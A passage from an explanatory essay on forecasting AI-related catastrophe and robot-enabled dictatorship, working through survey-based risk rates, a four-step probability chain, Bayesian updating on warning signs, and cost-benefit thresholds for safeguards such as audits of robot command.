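Caplan's own reasoning doesn't support spreading the risk evenly over time. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he writes that world government hardly seems a realistic threat today but will probably emerge over a few centuries, as a global culture weakens national identities. Since he puts the risk at only 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall, most of his 5 per cent must fall in later centuries. On that view, 0.4 per cent by 2100 is too high.

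AI could push the risk the other way. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), Caplan named anything that helps solve the problem of succession as the great technological danger. An AI system that kept following a dead ruler's instructions would help solve it, and the yearly risk would jump when someone built one. If half of Caplan's 5 per cent fell within a decade of very fast progress, that decade's rate would be about 0.25 per cent a year, roughly 50 times the even rate. An assessor who uses his figure for this century therefore has to decide whether the danger comes mainly from slow political union or from a sudden invention.

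### LEAP's forecasts of a catastrophe

In its survey of May and June 2026, LEAP asked panellists how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. They answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

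The table gives the median expert's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported them, and the yearly rates those answers imply. The rates for the first period assume four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

| | Slow: probability by the end | Slow: yearly rate | Rapid: probability by the end | Rapid: yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030 | 0.08% | 0.02% | 1% | 0.22% |
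| 2030 to 2050 | 1% | 0.05% | 5% | 0.21% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 2% | 0.02% | 10% | 0.11% |

For a later period, the calculation has to leave out the worlds in which the catastrophe has already happened. With rapid progress, the chance that it happens between 2030 and 2050 if it hasn't happened before is:

(0.05 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 4.04 per cent

That is 0.21 per cent a year over 20 years. The institute describes the risk as about five times as high if progress is rapid. This is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high.

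Taken literally, the answers mean that the yearly danger roughly halves after 2050 in both scenarios. Experts might believe this, because by then people could have learned to control AI. But the pattern may also be an accident of how surveys work. People like round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10 per cent, and medians of separate questions need not fit together. Suppose three forecasters answer as follows:

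| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 5 points |
| B | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| C | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 1 point |

The medians rise by four points, although two of the three forecasters expect a rise of only one point. An assessor who has the individual answers should calculate each forecaster's yearly rates first and then take the median of those. Without those answers, the rates above still show that risk is much higher in one scenario than in the other, but they are too rough to show when it peaks.

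Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written reasons that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into protective measures before a tenth of humanity died. The forecasts cover every way AI might kill that many people, and a war over AI is only one of these. A robotic dictatorship might kill far fewer.

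### How much depends on rapid progress

To get a single figure, an assessor has to weight the scenarios. If w is the probability of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative:

Total risk = w × risk if rapid + (1 − w) × risk if slow

| Probability of rapid progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 0.91% | 4.6% | 9.2% |

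Someone who moves from 10 to 90 per cent multiplies the risk by about five for 2030 and by about three for 2100.

LEAP also had a moderate scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average expert in the panel's first survey expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose rapid progress and 28 per cent to choose slow progress, which leaves 49 per cent for moderate progress. These are expected shares of votes and therefore poor substitutes for probabilities. An assessor who used them as probabilities would put the risk by 2100 at 3.8 per cent if moderate progress were as safe as slow progress and 7.8 per cent if it were as dangerous as rapid progress.

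Software and robots may also advance at different speeds. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…*, a forum post, reproduces the survey's slow scenario, in which household robots in 2030 can make coffee and load some dishwashers, but more slowly than most people and with occasional help. The post argues that even this is too optimistic for a slow scenario. A survey co-author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Both views could be partly right, because the scenario combines software tasks, which AI has been mastering quickly, with housework, which it hasn't. For robotic authoritarian control, the robots are the harder part, so the assessment below estimates progress in robots and software separately.

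### A worked assessment

The numbers in this assessment are illustrative. They show how to carry out the work, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it. The claim is:

> By 31 December of the stated year, the ruler of one of today's ten largest economies will be able to stay in power for a year even if most soldiers and police refuse his orders, because armed robots can do their work. The claim counts as true if a ruler does this, or if two independent research institutes publish findings that one could.

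The second condition is needed because a ruler with enough obedient robots may never face a refusal, and a claim that required one would miss the most secure kind of dictatorship. The drawback is that the institutes could be wrong.

Each step in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened. The three inputs are low, middle and high.

| Step | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
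| Robots: they can do an armed officer's whole job | 0.5 / 2 / 10% | 5 / 25 / 70% | 40 / 80 / 95% |
| Purchase: one of the ten governments has enough of them | 1 / 5 / 20% | 5 / 20 / 50% | 10 / 50 / 80% |
| Command: the ruler's orders reach them without passing anyone who could refuse | 5 / 20 / 50% | 5 / 20 / 50% | 5 / 30 / 60% |
| Upkeep: they keep working for a year despite strikes, hackers and suppliers | 2 / 10 / 30% | 10 / 30 / 60% | 20 / 50 / 80% |
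| All four | 0.000005 / 0.002 / 0.3% | 0.001 / 0.3 / 10.5% | 0.04 / 6 / 36% |

**Robots.** The middle figure for 2040 is 25 per cent. It starts from the 20 per cent that LEAP implies for AGI by 2039, adjusted upward because forecasters have tended to underestimate AI and downward because robot bodies lag behind software. The low figure suits someone who agrees with Brooks, and the high figure someone who expects cheap general-purpose robots before 2030 and rapid improvement after that.

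**Purchase.** The earlier example of a robot police force needed 10,000 robots for ten million people, or one for every thousand. At that ratio, Canada would need about 40,000 robots, and China or India about 1.4 million. At $20,000 each, 1.4 million robots would cost $28 billion, which a large state could afford. Even if armed police robots cost ten times as much, the price would probably not stop such a state. Limited manufacturing capacity might, and so might generals who don't want to buy robots that would replace them. Yann Riviere, a second professional forecaster on Metaculus, makes a similar point about civilian jobs, which is that replacing seven million workers takes a lot of robots, however capable they are. Two of the ten governments are already authoritarian, so the estimate doesn't depend on a democracy collapsing first.

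**Command.** This input hardly changes between 2030 and 2040, because it depends on laws, habits and a ruler's fear of his own machines more than on technology. It rises a little by 2100 because there would be more rulers, and more crises in which one of them could demand direct control.

**Upkeep.** Large economies make more of their own equipment than small ones, so foreign suppliers have less power over them. In 2030 people would still do nearly all the repairs and run the power stations, but by 2100 machines might do both.

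#### The range

Multiplying four low inputs gives an extreme lower bound on a middle estimate, and multiplying four high inputs gives an equally extreme upper bound. For 2040, the two bounds differ by a factor of 8,400. An assessor who is too low on one step may not be too low on the others, so some of the errors should cancel.

If the errors are independent, there is a simple way to combine them. For each step, divide the middle input by the low one. For 2040 this gives the factors 5, 4, 4 and 3. Multiplying them gives 240, the distance between the middle estimate and the lowest. The combined factor is smaller:

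F = exp √((ln 5)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 3)²) = about 16

On the high side, the four factors are 2.8, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, which combine to about 6. The range for 2040 is therefore about 0.02 per cent (0.3 per cent divided by 16) to about 1.8 per cent (0.3 per cent multiplied by 6).

| | Middle | Range if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.002% | 0.0001 to 0.03% |
| By 2040 | 0.3% | 0.02 to 1.8% |
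| By 2100 | 6% | 0.4 to 16% |

The errors are probably not fully independent, because rapid AI progress would make the robots better, the factories faster and the repairs easier at the same time. The true range therefore lies between the narrow range and the one obtained by multiplying the extremes.

The middle estimate for 2030, 1 in 50,000, is too small to take literally. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain omits an easier route, and a 1 per cent risk in that case, the omitted route alone adds 0.01 per cent, which is five times the middle estimate. It would be more honest to report the risk as "below 0.1 per cent".

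The middle estimates imply that the yearly risk rises from about 0.0005 per cent until 2030 to 0.03 per cent in the 2030s and 0.1 per cent after 2040. Applying the last rate to the next four years would give a risk of 0.4 per cent by 2030, about 200 times the middle estimate for that period.

#### The input that matters most

To find it, change one input from low to high and leave the others in the middle.

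| Input changed | Result for 2040 | Result for 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 0.06 to 0.84% | 3 to 7% |
| Purchase | 0.08 to 0.75% | 1.2 to 9.6% |
| Command | 0.08 to 0.75% | 1 to 12% |
| Upkeep | 0.1 to 0.6% | 2.4 to 9.6% |

The estimate for 2040 depends most on whether suitable robots exist, though only slightly more than on whether a government buys them and whether command of them is unchecked. For 2100 command matters most, because suitable robots will probably exist by then whatever anyone does. A government can't do much about the worldwide progress of robotics, but it can decide who may give its own robots orders. With the other inputs at their middle values, keeping the chance of unchecked command at 5 per cent instead of 30 would reduce the risk by 2100 from 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

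This ranking depends partly on how wide a range the assessor gives each input. If an assessor were very sure about command and gave it a narrow range, command would rank lower. The top-ranked input is therefore the one on which research would help most, which is not necessarily the most dangerous part of the scenario.

### Signs that should change an estimate

| Sign | Estimate | Direction | What to watch |
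|---|---|---|---|
| More robot soldiers per human soldier | Robotic control | Up | Armed robots that work without a remote operator |
| Orders that bypass human officers | Robotic control | Sharply up | Laws, contracts and exercises that give a leader direct command |
| A widening lead in AI weapons | Dominance and preventive war | Up for both | Whether rivals still copy new weapons before the leader has many |
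| Nuclear states lose confidence in their second-strike forces | Dominance and preventive war | Up for both | More warheads, higher alert, launch authority for junior commanders |
| Binding rules with inspections | Dominance and robotic control | Down | Whether leading powers join, and whether the rules cover police |

All of these estimates can fall as well as rise. The estimate for world dominance falls if a rival catches up, and the estimate for robotic dictatorship falls if a law requires several officials to approve an order.

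How far a sign should move an estimate depends on how often it would appear anyway. The rule, which comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, uses odds:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if the outcome is coming / chance of the sign if it is not)

The middle estimate for 2040 is 0.3 per cent. If an army then doubles its share of robots, the estimate should rise only a little, because armies that fear foreign enemies will do this too. The doubling might have a 90 per cent chance of happening if robotic control is coming and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't, which would multiply the odds by 1.5 and raise the estimate to 0.45 per cent. If a parliament instead lets the president command the robots alone, that might have a 60 per cent chance in the first case and only a 5 per cent chance in the second, which would multiply the odds by 12 and raise the estimate to 3.5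 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a change in who gives orders deserves more attention than a large purchase.

Signs often appear together because they share a cause. If a war leads a country to buy robots and shorten its chain of command in the same month, an assessor who applies both factors in full counts the war twice.

The result of the Geneva talks should change estimates only slightly. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the United States and Russia had opposed binding rules before the talks, so estimates should already have allowed for a weaker result. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* also lists Israel as an opponent. A treaty that all three joined should change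 estimates much more than one signed by a hundred states that don't build these weapons.

### How to report the result

A report of an estimate needs at least a range, the main assumptions and the date on which someone made it. It also helps to give one best figure, which should usually be the mean of the possible probabilities. In the example for 2040, an assessor might give a quarter of the weight to the low end, half to the middle and a quarter to the high end:

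0.25 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.8 = about 0.6 per cent

The mean is twice the middle estimate, and about three-quarters of it comes from the high end. Replacing the low estimate of 0.02 per cent with zero would barely change the mean. An assessor with a week left for research should therefore spend it checking whether the high end is realistic.

With the illustrative numbers, the report might read:

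> As of December 2026, there is an estimated chance of about 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 170, that by the end of 2040 a ruler of one of the ten largest economies will be able to use robots to govern without most of his soldiers and police. The range is 0.02 to 1.8 per cent. The estimate assumes about a one-in-four chance that suitable robots will exist by 2040. It would rise most if a government let its leader command such robots alone.

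Giving the figure both as a percentage and as "1 in 170" guards against the strong effect that a question's wording can have on the answer. The forum post on LEAP's scenarios describes a 2023 survey on human extinction by 2100. When respondents were asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they were asked for a "1 in X" chance and given examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Neither format is inherently correct, but assessors should publish a number only if they can defend it in both.

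Numbers this uncertain are still useful as a way to think, as long as readers can also see the range. Some people object that they are worse than words, but Caplan replies in Bostrom and Cirkovic that if someone calls two risks "serious", nobody can tell which one worries him more until he gives one a probability of 2 per cent and the other 0.1 per cent. Explicit probabilities also force people to revise them when they learn something new.

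### How to act when the range spans a factor of a hundred

The range for 2040 runs from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 55. It is tempting to wait until someone narrows it, but for many decisions the exact figure doesn't matter. A government only needs to know whether the risk is above the level at which a particular safeguard becomes worth its cost:

Break-even probability = cost / (harm × share of the risk that the safeguard removes)

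Caplan gives an example of this kind of reasoning on Econlib. At a standard value of $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk to each of seven billion people has an expected cost of $70 billion. A book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of removing that risk would be worth $70,000. Caplan also says he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenarios in his own chapter. This is consistent with his estimate, because a risk can be too small for one person to worry about and still justify spending a lot of public money to reduce it.

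We can apply the same values to a hypothetical dictatorship that rules 100 million people for 50 years. If a year of oppression is a tenth as bad as a lost year of life, the harm equals 500 million lost years. At $10 million for a life with 40 years left, a year is worth $250,000, so the harm comes to $125 trillion. We also assume that each safeguard removes a tenth of the risk, and we use invented costs for the safeguards.

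| Safeguard | Cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of who can command the robots | $2 billion | 0.016% |
| Several independent suppliers | $50 billion | 0.4% |
| A human force large enough to stop the robots | $500 billion | 4% |

The audits are worth paying for anywhere in the range, since even the low end of 0.02 per cent is above break-even. The large human force isn't worth paying for anywhere in the range, at least for this purpose. Only the decision about suppliers depends on the true figure. The mean of 0.6 per cent slightly favours buying from several suppliers, so a study that could change that decision might be worth doing first.

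A fixed threshold would work badly in these cases. According to IDM, many risk frameworks class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would require action. The risk in this example stays far below that level, so an official who acted only above 10 per cent would refuse even the cheap audits.

The break-even figures depend on how bad a dictatorship would be, which is uncertain. If a year of oppression were only a hundredth as bad as a lost year, the figures would all be ten times higher, and the audits would need a probability of 0.16 per cent to break even. Safeguards can also do harm. Caplan thinks people underrate moderation and inaction, because many of the problems that totalitarian governments set out to solve were less terrible than the solutions. A body with the power to inspect every robot army in the world would also give people seeking power a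 reason to take it over.

That is a reason to begin with reversible measures that give nobody new power. On the middle estimates, almost none of the risk falls before 2030, so a government has a few years to study the expensive options. But rules about command are easiest to pass while the army has few robots and no leader is used to commanding them directly.
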